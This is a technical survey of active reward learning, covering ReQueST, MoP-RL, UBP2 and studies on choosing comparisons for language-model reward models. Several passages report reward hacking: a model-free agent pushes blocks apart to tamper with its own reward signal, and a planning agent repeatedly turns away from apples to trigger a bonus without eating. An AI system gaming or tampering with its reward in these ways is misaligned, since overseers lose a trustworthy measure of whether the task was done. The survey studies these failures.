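ReQueST's 2019 tests relied on simulated users and two-dimensional environments. Later systems kept the learned dynamics model but handled uncertainty about the reward differently. Rahtz and colleagues applied ReQueST to a three-dimensional task with human data and dropped the ensemble of reward models. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) introduced MoP-RL, which uses an ensemble to choose which imagined trajectories to compare. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave a planner a bonus for uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics and the long-term value of its actions. Only the UBP2 experiments measured how much reward uncertainty added to planning, and they found that it added much less than uncertainty about the dynamics.

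### When the simulator is wrong

A planner that searches for the highest predicted return tends to find action sequences whose returns the dynamics model overestimates. Researchers call this model exploitation. It resembles reward hacking, except that the planner exploits errors in the dynamics model rather than in the reward. Suppose 128 action sequences have the same true return, and errors shift each predicted return by an independent, normally distributed amount with mean zero. The highest predicted return then exceeds the true return by about 2.6 standard deviations on average.

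These errors also make disagreement among reward models harder to interpret. Suppose three reward models have learned from clear images that approaching an apple is good. The dynamics model then produces a half-transparent apple, and the reward models predict 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1. This disagreement, a standard deviation of 0.41, could prompt a request for more labels about apples, even though all three models might predict 0.8 for the solid apple in the real environment. A better dynamics model would remove the disagreement without any new labels.

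Agreement among the reward models can also be misleading. If the dynamics model lets an imagined robot pass through a wall to reach its goal, every reward model may correctly predict that the goal is good. Comparing their predictions would not reveal the error, which is in the route predicted by the dynamics model.

The damage depends on how a system uses disagreement. A query rule that favours disagreement may show people distorted images, and their answers will teach the reward models little about the task. An exploration bonus may send the agent after states that don't exist. A penalty on disagreement may keep the agent away from safe behaviour that the dynamics model depicts badly.

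### ReQueST with human data

In Rahtz and colleagues' task, the agent sees an arena from a first-person view and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In the cliff-edge version, the arena has no walls and the agent can fall off. Twenty contractors explored the arena for a total of 160 person-hours while trying to avoid the edge. Their 15,000 runs served as training data for the dynamics model.

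Contractors then drew reward sketches for short clips that the dynamics model had generated. A reward sketch is a curve that shows how well the agent is doing at every moment on a scale from −1 to 1. The sketches took another 10 person-hours. At deployment, the agent simulated 128 random action sequences of 100 steps each, took the first 50 actions of the best one and planned again.

This procedure produced 3 to 20 times fewer falls than model-free training, in which an agent learns by acting in the real environment without a dynamics model. The model-free agent ate all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on the platform. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, and all the falls in its training were caused by contractors making mistakes while they explored.

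Rahtz and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure after deleting every recording that contained an unsafe event, and the deployed agent's safety did not change significantly. A simulator can therefore be useful even if it has no recorded accidents to learn from, at least when people can recognise that danger is close. The contractors gave negative rewards near the edge, so the agent learned to keep away from it. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some tasks have no such warning zone. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its grip.

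A second version of the task tested whether agents would tamper with their own reward. The distance between two blocks indicated the true reward, and touching either block counted as unsafe. The model-free agent pushed the blocks apart to give itself a permanently high reward and barely performed the task. The ReQueST agent used its learned reward model instead of the blocks' signal and was the only agent that could do the task.

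### Queries without an ensemble

The system used a single reward network. The first 500 clips came from random action sequences. For the next 200, an optimiser searched for actions that would give the highest predicted reward in 100 clips and the lowest in the other 100. The system omitted the original method's disagreement and novelty queries. Rahtz and colleagues trained three reward models with different random seeds, but they used them to repeat the evaluation and never combined them into an ensemble.

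They report no test of that choice, so their results don't show whether disagreement queries would have helped. Computing time is an unlikely reason for the omission, since the reward model trained in about an hour on one graphics processor, while each dynamics model took about two weeks on eight. A more plausible reason is that, in the earlier ablation, reward-minimising queries had mattered most in Car Racing, the original domain closest to this one.

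Better queries could have saved at most 6% of the human time, because exploration took the other 94%. The agent's performance also stopped improving after roughly 250 sketches. Better queries might still have improved the final agent, particularly by finding rare events. When Rahtz and colleagues replaced sketches with ReQueST's original labels of good, unsafe and neutral, the agent barely managed to eat one apple consistently. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an agent eating an apple, so the reward model had very few examples of success.

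The dynamics model made visible errors. Apples appeared and disappeared, and long sequences sometimes became a jumble of colours. The predicted reward fluctuated along with the images. A reward-model ensemble would probably have disagreed about many of these frames, so choosing queries by disagreement could have selected mostly faulty frames.

Rahtz and colleagues limited the problem in several ways. They trained the dynamics model on predictions many steps ahead, which helps long sequences stay coherent, and started each imagined clip from a real image. Their optimiser adjusted only the actions, so the dynamics model determined every later image. The original ReQueST could also adjust the states, so it needed a separate term to keep them realistic. But their published procedure has no term that keeps the optimiser away from actions whose consequences the dynamics model predicts badly.

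For the distorted frames that remained, contractors were instructed to draw a reward of 0 if a clip was too blurry to understand and to treat a half-visible apple as absent. These rules made the labels more consistent, but they also trained the reward model to score incoherent futures as neutral. A planner that relies on this model is therefore not penalized for choosing actions whose outcomes it cannot predict.

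### A low test loss and a poor agent

Rahtz and colleagues found that a reward model's test loss (its prediction error on labels held back from training) correlated relatively poorly with the agent's performance. They suspected two main causes.

One was that the held-back clips came from random actions or from a search for extreme rewards, so they did not represent the situations the deployed agent would meet. The other was that the agent depended on exact reward values, which contractors could not sketch consistently. The sketches measured closeness to an apple, which would teach an agent to stand beside the apple forever, so Rahtz and colleagues added a hand-written bonus for eating it. The agent received 100 points when the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it should when an apple disappears.

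Suppose the correct prediction beside an apple is 0.71 and the reward model outputs 0.69. The squared error is only 0.0004, but the output falls below the threshold, so the planner's predicted return omits the 100 points. A reward model with a larger average error could produce a better agent if its output always crossed the threshold beside an apple.

The agent also learned to trigger the bonus without eating. It walked up to an apple, turned sharply away so that the predicted reward dropped, then looked back and did the same again. An ensemble would not have prevented this, because the agent would still get the bonus even if every member predicted the distance to the apple correctly.

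Because the correlation is weak, the query rule that lowers the test loss most may not produce the best agent. Rahtz and colleagues ended up choosing the reward model's settings by running agents in the "real" environment. They acknowledge that designers of a real-world system could not do this, because it would mean deploying the agents whose safety is in question.

### MoP-RL: choosing among the planner's own trajectories

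MoP-RL stands for model-based preference-based reinforcement learning. It returns to pairwise comparisons, which ask less of people than labelling every moment of a trajectory. Unlike ReQueST, it lets the agent act in the real environment while the reward model is still learning. The planner uses the cross-entropy method:

1. It samples many action sequences from a probability distribution.
2. The dynamics model predicts the trajectory that each sequence would produce, and the reward model scores it.
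3. The planner keeps the highest-scoring sequences, called elites, and shifts the distribution towards them.
4. It repeats these steps several times, then executes the first action of the final average sequence and starts again from the new state.

This search produces imagined trajectories as a by-product, and MoP-RL builds its queries from them. At one random moment in each episode, it saves some elites from the last iteration and some lower-scoring trajectories from earlier ones. Using only the final elites would often give people two nearly identical trajectories to compare. The final elites are still useful because they show what the agent currently plans to do, so people can correct the reward model if it has learned to favour bad behaviour.

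MoP-RL then ranks the possible pairs by information gain, the amount that an answer should reveal about the person's reward function $r$. Let $y$ be the answer to a comparison and $\mathcal D$ the comparisons collected so far. The score is

$$I(r;y\mid\mathcal D)=H(y\mid\mathcal D)-\mathbb E_{r\sim p(r\mid\mathcal D)}\big[H(y\mid r,\mathcal D)\big],$$

where $p(r\mid\mathcal D)$, the posterior, says how plausible each reward function is given the answers. Liu and colleagues estimate it with an ensemble of reward networks, though their paper doesn't give the number of networks. If each network counts as one equally plausible reward function, the score is the same information measure that Clarke tested. For three networks that predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the score is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits.

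Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, a model-free system, using error-free synthetic labels. Both systems used the same number of queries in each task. For the two mazes, the table gives each system's best result without demonstrations. For the task in which a robot arm scratches an itch, it gives the reported result. Runs before reward learning are used to train the dynamics model in MoP-RL and to let the agent explore without a reward in PEBBLE.

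| Task and queries | System | Runs before reward learning | Runs during reward learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with coordinates, 60 queries | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
| | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% success |
| Maze with images, 1,000 queries | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% success |
| | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% success |
| Itch scratching, 80 queries | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | Reward of −46.1 |
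| | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | Reward of −26.9 |

MoP-RL needed far fewer runs once reward learning had begun, but more in total on two of the three tasks. Liu and colleagues argue that one dynamics model can serve many users with different preferences. In the simpler maze, if PEBBLE could also reuse its initial exploration, both methods would need 1,150 runs in total for five users, and MoP-RL would need fewer for six or more. The image maze is MoP-RL's clearest success because it used fewer runs there both during reward learning and in total. Pre-training the reward model on ten imperfect demonstrations raised MoP-RL's success rate in that maze from 25% to 68.8%, or from 4 to 11 of 16 test runs.

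None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the ensemble. Liu and colleagues did not run MoP-RL with randomly chosen pairs, so the gains could come entirely from planning with a dynamics model. Both systems received the same number of queries by design, so the experiments also don't measure how many labels information gain could save.

MoP-RL has little protection against dynamics errors when it chooses queries. Replanning after every action limits the harm while the agent is moving, because each new plan starts from a real state. But people judge the whole imagined trajectory. If it passes through a wall and reaches the goal, a person who judges the outcome will prefer it. The label is correct, but the planner will keep trying to send the agent through the wall. Only more data about the environment would correct the route, and the published algorithm trains the dynamics model once,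 before the first query. During planning, MoP-RL also adds a bonus for states unlike those the agent has visited, where the dynamics model is probably least reliable.

### UBP2: planning for return and uncertainty

UBP2 (uncertainty-balanced preference planning) starts without recordings, demonstrations or a trained dynamics model, and learns everything while the agent acts. It keeps an ensemble of reward models, an ensemble of dynamics models and an ensemble of value functions. A value function predicts the total reward that will follow after the planner's short horizon ends. For a sequence of imagined states and actions, the planner maximises

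$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\mu^r_t+\lambda_r\sigma^r_t+\lambda_d\sigma^d_t\big)+\gamma^H\big(\mu^q_H+\lambda_q\sigma^q_H\big)\right].$$

Here $\mu^r_t$ is the mean predicted reward at step $t$, $\mu^q_H$ is the mean predicted value at the horizon $H$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The terms $\sigma^r$, $\sigma^d$ and $\sigma^q$ are the uncertainties about reward, dynamics and value, and the three $\lambda$ weights set the size of each bonus. During training, UBP2 raises a weight when the current policy's actions are less uncertain than those of a slowly updated copy of the policy, and lowers it when they are more uncertain.

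Nabail and colleagues measure uncertainty in the dynamics and value functions by the ordinary disagreement between ensemble members. For the reward, they use the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which has the same form as the information measure but uses a different definition of entropy. They chose it because it separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, whereas ordinary disagreement between their models mixes the two.

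UBP2 collects more data where its dynamics models are uncertain. If a plan has a high score because the models disagree, the agent carries out the plan's first action and records what happens. The new data make the models more accurate there, which reduces their disagreement and the bonus for it. This can also correct errors that all the models share, if the planner exploits them, because acting on the plan produces data that contradict the models' predictions. The method is risky for a physical robot, since the agent deliberately tries actions with uncertain results.

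UBP2 also takes every query from behaviour that the agent has carried out, so nobody has to label a distorted prediction. However, its planner still computes reward uncertainty on imagined states, so disagreement about an impossible state can wrongly encourage exploration. The planner then adds this reward bonus to the dynamics bonus as if the two provided separate information.

Once the agent has used up its query budget, the planner stops and a learned policy takes over. UBP2 trains this policy on the mean predicted value, without an uncertainty bonus.

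### What the theorem guarantees

Nabail and colleagues prove a bound on cumulative regret, which is the total return that the agent loses over $N$ episodes by not following the best policy from the start. With high probability,

$$R_N\le\mathcal O\Big(H^3\sqrt N\,\big(\Gamma_d^{3/2}+\Gamma_r^{3/2}\big)+e_{q,N}\Big).$$

$\Gamma_d$ and $\Gamma_r$ measure the maximum information that roughly $N\log N$ observations could provide about the dynamics and the reward, and $e_{q,N}$ is the accumulated error in the value estimates. If the last term and both $\Gamma$ terms grow slowly enough, regret is sublinear, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. If regret grew in proportion to $\sqrt N$, four times as many episodes would halve the average loss.

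The proof assumes that the reward and dynamics models are Gaussian processes, statistical models whose uncertainty has an exact formula, and that their errors stay within a known multiple of that uncertainty. The implementation uses deep ensembles, which don't guarantee this error bound, as Nabail and colleagues acknowledge. They also say that the analysis could treat the error from learning a reward through comparisons more explicitly.

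The main theorem also assumes that the planner always finds the best plan. A version without this assumption adds the planner's errors to the regret bound. With a fixed amount of computation, the sum of these errors can grow in proportion to the number of episodes, in which case the bound no longer guarantees that the average regret per episode approaches zero.

Even under ideal assumptions, the guarantee becomes informative only after a very large number of episodes. For a commonly used class of very smooth functions with ten combined state and action dimensions, the bound contains $(\log N)^{16.5}$, which is about $7\times10^{13}$ after $N = 1{,}000$ episodes, using natural logarithms. The practical evidence for UBP2 therefore comes from the experiments.

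### Which uncertainty helped

Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with budgets of 500 to 10,000 synthetic labels and 10 or 15 runs per task. They averaged success over all of training, so faster learning raises the score even if final performance is the same. UBP2 averaged 76.1%, compared with 62.6% for the same system without its uncertainty bonuses or query rule, 61.6% for a model-free system called MRN, and 60.8% for RUNE, which gives a model-free agent a bonus for reward disagreement. The largest gains over the version without uncertainty were on two of the harder tasks, Sweep Into (from 1.1% to 36.4%) and Drawer Open (from 43.7% to 77.7%).

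The ablations, with five runs per task, allow a closer comparison. For each bonus, three pairs of variants differ only in whether the planner receives that bonus. All of these variants use UBP2's query rule.

| Bonus in the planner | Change in average success for each pair, in percentage points | Mean change |
|---|---|---|
| Reward uncertainty | +0.6, +3.5, −2.7 | +0.5 |
| Dynamics uncertainty | +6.3, +3.0, +6.6 | +5.3 |
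| Value uncertainty | +1.8, +4.7, +2.1 | +2.9 |

The planner clearly benefited more from uncertainty about the dynamics than from disagreement among reward models. When Nabail and colleagues removed only the reward bonus, the system did worse on six tasks and better on four. On Door Open, success rose from 70.7% to 84.5% without the bonus. With so few runs, these results are consistent with the reward bonus either helping or hurting slightly.

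The value bonus may hide part of the reward ensemble's contribution. Each value function learns from the predictions of one reward model, so when those predictions differ, the value functions also differ. Removing $\sigma^r$ from the planner's score therefore leaves some reward uncertainty in $\sigma^q$. Training all the value functions on the average reward would separate the reward ensemble's contribution from that of the value bonus.

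Removing the query rule had a larger effect, lowering average success from 76.1% to 69.3%. For each pair of segments, the rule adds the mean and standard deviation of the members' predicted probabilities that a person will prefer the first segment. This doesn't quite favour high reward and high uncertainty, although Nabail and colleagues describe it that way. If every member predicts 0.95, the pair scores 0.95, even though the answer is almost certain. Predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 score only about 0.83. Swapping the order of the segments in the first pair would reduce its score to 0.05.

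In a separate test, the rule nevertheless outperformed selection by disagreement and by entropy on the harder tasks. Perhaps a pair with a clear favourite often contains behaviour close to what the agent will do next, which would make the label relevant even if it is predictable. The test did not include random selection, so disagreement and entropy may have been poor choices for these tasks.

Planning 11 steps ahead instead of 7 improved success on three tasks, but lowered it from 93.4% to 86.1% on Handle Press and from 36.4% to 15.0% on Sweep Into. This mixed pattern is consistent with errors in the dynamics model, since a longer horizon lets the planner foresee more but each additional step builds on earlier errors. On Cheetah Run with image inputs, a model-free system beat UBP2, although UBP2 still beat its own version without uncertainty.

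### Avoiding uncertainty or repairing its cause

Nabail and colleagues also reversed the sign of the bonuses after training, so that the planner avoided uncertain trajectories. Success fell on all four tasks tested, from 86.2% to 51.0% on Coffee Button, from 89.5% to 85.9% on Faucet Open, from 36.4% to 6.4% on Sweep Into, and from 77.7% to 30.8% on Drawer Open. Nabail and colleagues speculate that the uncertainty estimates are useful for exploration but are not a reliable measure of risk.

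The test may overstate the harm from the penalty. The standard evaluation used the learned policy and the cautious version used the planner, so the controller changed along with the treatment of uncertainty. Testing the planner with neither a bonus nor a penalty would have helped separate the two effects. The tasks measured success, not accidents, so they could not show whether the cautious agent was safer.

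*RENEW* (2026) uses human preferences to correct the dynamics model instead. It samples pairs of imagined segments in proportion to the dynamics model's epistemic uncertainty and asks a person which one they prefer. It then applies the Bradley-Terry rule, with each segment's log probability in place of its total reward, to train the dynamics model to make the preferred segment more likely. If the model assigns one segment three times the probability of the other, the predicted chance that the person will prefer it is 75%.

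For the robot that passes through a wall, this type of query could correct the impossible route directly, which a label about the goal cannot do. But the person has to choose the more realistic segment, even when the other shows a better outcome. If they chose the impossible success, they would teach the dynamics model that robots can pass through walls.

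## Language models: choosing which responses to compare

Comparing two Atari clips took only a few seconds, so choosing better queries could save little money. Judging text takes much longer. Gleave and Irving (2022) assume that comparing two summaries of a document takes five minutes in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

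There is therefore more reason to choose queries well for language models than there was for games. But three influential systems built between 2019 and 2022 each trained on the output of a single reward model and did not select comparisons by uncertainty. When Gleave and Irving tested selection by ensemble disagreement on human judgements of summaries, it did no better than random selection. A later system saved many labels, but it used a different selection rule, and its raters were simulated.

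A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers first pretrain it on a large collection of text, then fine-tune it (train it further) for a particular purpose. A query consists of a prompt, such as a long post to summarise, and two or more responses, which take the place of the segments in earlier systems. To build a reward model, researchers copy the pretrained network and replace its last layer with a randomly initialised one that outputs a single number. They start from a pretrained network because a few thousand comparisons could not teach a network to read.

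### Early systems with one reward model

Several researchers from the 2017 and 2018 projects also worked on *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). They fine-tuned a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Each query showed four responses and asked for the best one, which spread the cost of reading the prompt over more options. The Bradley-Terry rule extends naturally to this case. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_0,\dots,y_3$, the predicted probability that a person picks $y_b$ is

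$$\hat P(b)=\frac{e^{\hat r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3}e^{\hat r(x,y_i)}}.$$

The system drew the four responses at random from a language model and used one reward model. Ziegler and colleagues do not explain why they trained only one, although the 2018 Atari project had already dropped its ensemble.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" tests whether it matters which model generates the responses. In the offline version, all the labels covered responses from the original language model. In the online version, people also judged responses from the policy as it improved, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during the process. With 60,000 labels, evaluators preferred the online version's summaries to the offline version's for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. On the style tasks, which needed only 5,000 labels, the two versions performed about equally.

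Collecting labels online made the software hard to debug, and the reward model was sometimes trained on bad labels before anyone had identified the worker responsible. Ziegler and colleagues therefore planned to collect labels in large batches. They noted that this would suit active learning, because existing methods for selecting a batch of training examples would apply directly to the reward model.

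The most serious problem for Ziegler and colleagues was that their summarising policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred the results to human-written summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The researchers suspected that some labellers looked for copied text as a quick check on accuracy. The members of an ensemble trained on these labels would probably all have given copied text high scores, so disagreement between them would not have revealed the problem.

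The next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), moved to large batches, supervised its labellers more closely, and gathered about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. The researchers tried 3 to 10 random seeds for their reward models and kept the model that did best on held-back comparisons, because the order of the data and the starting weights of the last layer both affected the results. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had relied on the same two sources of variation to build deep ensembles. Stiennon and colleagues could therefore have used their models as an ensemble, but they don't explain why they kept one instead of combining several.

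*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that the team had no systematic plan for choosing which policies' summaries to compare and chose "what seemed best at the time". According to the published label counts, about 37% of the final comparisons included at least one summary from a policy optimised against an earlier reward model. Some of these policies were trained with reinforcement learning, while others generated up to 512 summaries and kept the one with the highest predicted reward. Like the reward-maximising queries in ReQueST, such comparisons can expose text that the reward model overrates, and they don't need an ensemble.

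The same project gives a rough estimate of how much better selection could help. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. A selection rule that made each label as useful as two random ones would therefore have improved accuracy only slightly, but it could have reached the same accuracy with half the labels. The full set took thousands of hours of human work.

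Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summaries to general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They trained a single reward model with 6 billion parameters and used it for policies of every size, up to 175 billion parameters. They chose this size because a reward model with 175 billion parameters was less stable to train and would have greatly increased the compute needed for reinforcement learning. An ensemble would also have needed more compute, which may be why they didn't use one.

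To speed up labelling, Ouyang and colleagues asked people to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, but because these overlap, they carry much less information than 36 independent yes-or-no answers. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, compared with 36 bits for the independent answers. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They prevented this by training on all the comparisons from each prompt at once.

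In a separate experiment, the researchers divided their labellers into five groups and trained each reward model on four of them. The models predicted the choices of the labellers in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. The experiment measured how well a reward model transfers to new labellers. The researchers did not combine the models or use their disagreement to choose queries.

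### Testing disagreement on human judgements of summaries

Gleave and Irving knew of no earlier attempt to select comparisons actively when fine-tuning a language model. Irving had worked on both the 2018 Atari system and the 2019 language-model system. He and Gleave used comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had already collected, so they could test selection rules on real human judgements without hiring people to make new ones.

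Every member of their ensemble began as a copy of the same pretrained language model, with its own randomly initialized last layer. They then fine-tuned all the layers, so the inherited layers could also come to differ between members. For each member, they randomly gave every comparison a weight of 2 or 0, with equal probability, and kept these weights in later passes through the data. Each member therefore learned from about half of the comparisons, and any two members shared about a quarter of the full set, which was less overlap than in the 2017 ensemble.

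For the main test, the system could choose 4,096 comparisons from a training set of 92,858. Each time, it drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label for one of them. Gleave and Irving compared four ways of choosing that one:

- Random selection ignored the reward models.
- Uncertainty sampling took the comparison whose predicted probability was closest to 50%.
- Thompson sampling picked one ensemble member at random and took the comparison for which that member predicted the highest reward.
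- Variance selection took the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most, as in the 2017 system.

No method significantly outperformed random selection after either 1,024 or 4,096 labels. This was true both on held-out Reddit comparisons and on summaries of news articles, a type of text the reward models had not been trained on. The researchers ran each method with five random seeds.

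However, the experiment could have missed a useful reduction in the number of labels needed. A reward model of the same size, trained on all the comparisons, agreed with human labels 61.8% of the time (95% confidence interval ±3 points). If doubling the data adds about 1.1 points, a rule that halved the number of labels needed would change accuracy by less than that margin of error. The 1.1-point estimate comes from datasets of 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, and each label may matter more when there are only 4,096. Even so, the result is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a modest one.

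### Calibration and the correlation with error

Uncertainty sampling may have failed because people often disagree about which summary is better, since summaries differ in many ways at once. Stiennon and colleagues found that two labellers chose the same summary 72% of the time, and that researchers agreed with each other on only about 65% of the hardest pairs. Many of the pairs with predictions near 50% may therefore have been ones that people would also disagree about. Gleave and Irving suggest that this aleatoric uncertainty varied so much between comparisons that it masked the epistemic uncertainty.

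Variance selection should avoid this problem if the members' disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty. The researchers first checked the ensemble's average predictions and found them well calibrated. When a calibrated model gives a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people prefer it about 70% of the time.

But good calibration doesn't show that a model can identify its own mistakes. Suppose the average prediction is 60% for each of 100 pairs. The true probability might be 60% for all of them, in which case the model has nothing left to learn. Or it might be 90% for half of the pairs and 30% for the rest. Either way, people would choose the predicted summary in about 60 of the 100 pairs, so the calibration would look equally good. But in the second case, every prediction would be wrong by 30 points.

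Gleave and Irving needed the true probabilities to measure such errors, so they trained one reward model on the full set of human labels and treated it as an oracle. They then sampled new labels from the oracle's predictions and trained ensembles on part of this synthetic data. For each comparison, they calculated the variance across the ensemble's members and the ensemble's error, which they defined as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its prediction and the oracle's. If the oracle predicts 80% and the ensemble predicts 60%, the error is about 0.1 nats.

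The rank correlation between variance and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, the highest value found. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that comparisons with higher variance always had larger errors, and 0 would mean no relationship. If the two quantities follow a joint normal distribution after rescaling, then of two randomly chosen comparisons, the one with the higher variance would have the larger error 58% of the time with three members and 62% with 42, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger reward models did modestly better. Giving the members different data also seemed to help slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

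Choosing among 16 candidates helps little when the signal is weak. With perfect estimates, the ensemble would pick the comparison with the largest error, which would be about 1.8 standard deviations above the average on that rescaled measure. At a correlation of 0.36, its pick would be only about 0.65 standard deviations above the average.

Gleave and Irving conclude that poor uncertainty estimates largely caused the active-learning result. They think the variance rule is unlikely to have been the main problem, because it had worked in 2017. That argument is weak because, although they count the 2017 rule as an improvement on about three quarters of the tasks, those ablations gave mixed results from only a few runs each. The dataset could also be responsible, since no selection rule could do much better than random selection if most of the comparisons were about equally informative.

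### The shared-pretraining explanation

Gleave and Irving suspect that the members' disagreement revealed so little about their errors because the members all came from one pretrained model and were too similar. The Atari reward models started from random weights and had to learn to interpret the screen from scratch, so they could learn different interpretations. Reward models built from the same language model begin training on comparisons with almost all their knowledge of text in common.

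They argue that fine-tuning needs few labels because the network stays close to its pretrained starting point, but that ensemble members that all stay close to the same starting point also stay close to one another. Pretraining may therefore undermine active learning, even though both aim to reduce the number of labels.

The reward models of Stiennon and colleagues made the kind of error that ensemble members might share. When people improved a summary and made it shorter, other human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time. This bias towards longer summaries might come from the labels, from pretraining or from both. Either way, new random weights in the last layer would be unlikely to remove it, and the members would agree on the wrong answer.

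The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Disagreement between ensemble members had a low correlation with error, and earlier successes with ensembles had mostly involved networks trained from scratch. Gleave and Irving offered the explanation as a conjecture and did not train an ensemble from separately pretrained models, although later work on over-optimisation did. It is also unclear whether a shared starting point makes members identical in practice, since Stiennon and colleagues found that seeds varied enough to make choosing the best one worthwhile. However, models can differ in overall accuracy without their disagreement showing where they are wrong.

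Gleave and Irving propose several remedies, including pretraining several smaller language models instead of one large one. They also propose simulating a very large ensemble with a hypermodel, a network that turns random noise into the weights of a reward model. Extrapolating from their results, they suggest that thousands of members might give adequate estimates even with shared pretraining.

### Looking for the best response

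The strongest positive result came two years later, from researchers at Google DeepMind and Stanford. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, represented uncertainty with an epistemic neural network. Besides the prompt $x$ and response $y$, this network takes a random input $z$, and each value of $z$ gives a different reward function $\hat r(x,y\mid z)$. An ordinary ensemble is the special case in which $z$ is the number of a member. The training loss averages over $z$ and includes a term that keeps the weights $\theta$ near their random starting values $\tilde\theta$:

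$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\lambda\lVert\theta-\tilde\theta\rVert_2+\mathbb E_z\big[\mathcal L(\theta\mid\mathcal D,z)\big].$$

Before training, different values of $z$ give different reward functions. The first term preserves some of these differences where the labels don't determine the reward.

Each query began with a random prompt from a public dataset of requests for help. Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, generated 100 responses, and a selection rule chose two of them for comparison. The researchers tested four rules:

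- Passive exploration compared two responses sampled from the language model, as most systems did at the time.
- Boltzmann exploration used a single reward model and favoured responses with high predicted reward.
- Infomax took the pair for which the predicted preference varied most across values of $z$, which is essentially the 2017 variance rule.
- Double Thompson sampling drew one value of $z$ and took the response with the highest reward under it, then drew new values until one of them favoured a different response. If this failed after a set number of attempts, it took the second response at random.

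A small example shows how the last two rules differ. Suppose that three reward functions are equally plausible and give four responses these rewards:

| Response | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| D | −4 | 0 | −4 |

Infomax compares C with D because the variance of the predicted preference is 0.21 for that pair and only 0.05 for A and B. But all three functions rank C and D below A and B, so the answer doesn't help find the best response. The earlier example of a robot's two falls shows the same weakness. Double Thompson sampling ranks A first when it draws function 1 or 3 and B first when it draws function 2, so it almost always compares A with B.

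To measure performance, Dwaracherla and colleagues generated 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts, used the learned reward model to pick the best, and calculated how often that response would beat a single ordinary one. Double Thompson sampling reached high win rates with far fewer queries than passive exploration. It also beat infomax and Boltzmann exploration, the best rule they found for a single reward model. Also in 2024, Melo and colleagues' *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* applied Bayesian active learning, the approach behind Houlsby and colleagues' mutual-information rule, to comparisons of text.

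Infomax and double Thompson sampling both used an epistemic network, so the gap between them reflects the choice of rule. The advantage over Boltzmann exploration is harder to interpret because that method used a different kind of reward model as well as a different rule, and an epistemic network might predict rewards more accurately even if it learned from the same comparisons. Running passive exploration with the epistemic network would separate the effect of the model from that of the rule, as the "random queries" ablation did in 2017.

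The results also apply to fairly mild optimisation. According to a formula from Stiennon and colleagues, choosing the best of 100 responses moves the policy about 3.6 nats from the original model in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Their final policies, trained by reinforcement learning, moved 14 and 18 nats. A policy that moves further produces text less like the original model's, and the reward model may need different comparisons to score it accurately.

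### Why the outcomes differ

The 2022 and 2024 experiments differ in almost every part of the design, so no single cause can account for the contrast.

| | Gleave and Irving | Dwaracherla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | One, with all layers fine-tuned | One, with its layers frozen |
| Choice for each query | 1 of 16 existing comparisons | 2 of 100 new responses to a random prompt |
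| Labels | Human | Simulated |
| Measure of success | Accuracy on held-back comparisons | Quality of the best of 100 responses |
| Best rule compared with random sampling | No significant difference | Far fewer queries |

The first row is a problem for the shared-pretraining explanation. Dwaracherla and colleagues also used one pretrained model, and their reward functions shared more of it. All of them used the same fixed features from Gemini Nano and differed only in a small network on top. If those features failed to distinguish two responses, every reward function would have given both the same score. Yet the uncertainty estimates were apparently still useful for choosing queries, so shared pretraining doesn't make such estimates useless, though it may weaken disagreement. Keeping the weights near varied starting values may have preserved diversity that ordinary fine-tuning would lose.

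The candidate pools differed even more. The 2022 system could choose only among existing pairs, and Gleave and Irving warn that this restriction may underestimate the benefit of active learning. The 2024 system had 100 new responses for each prompt, and so 4,950 possible pairs. It could also select unusually good responses for comparison, which passive exploration rarely does. A random pair includes a response from the top 5% only about 10% of the time, yet the final system has to choose among responses of that quality.

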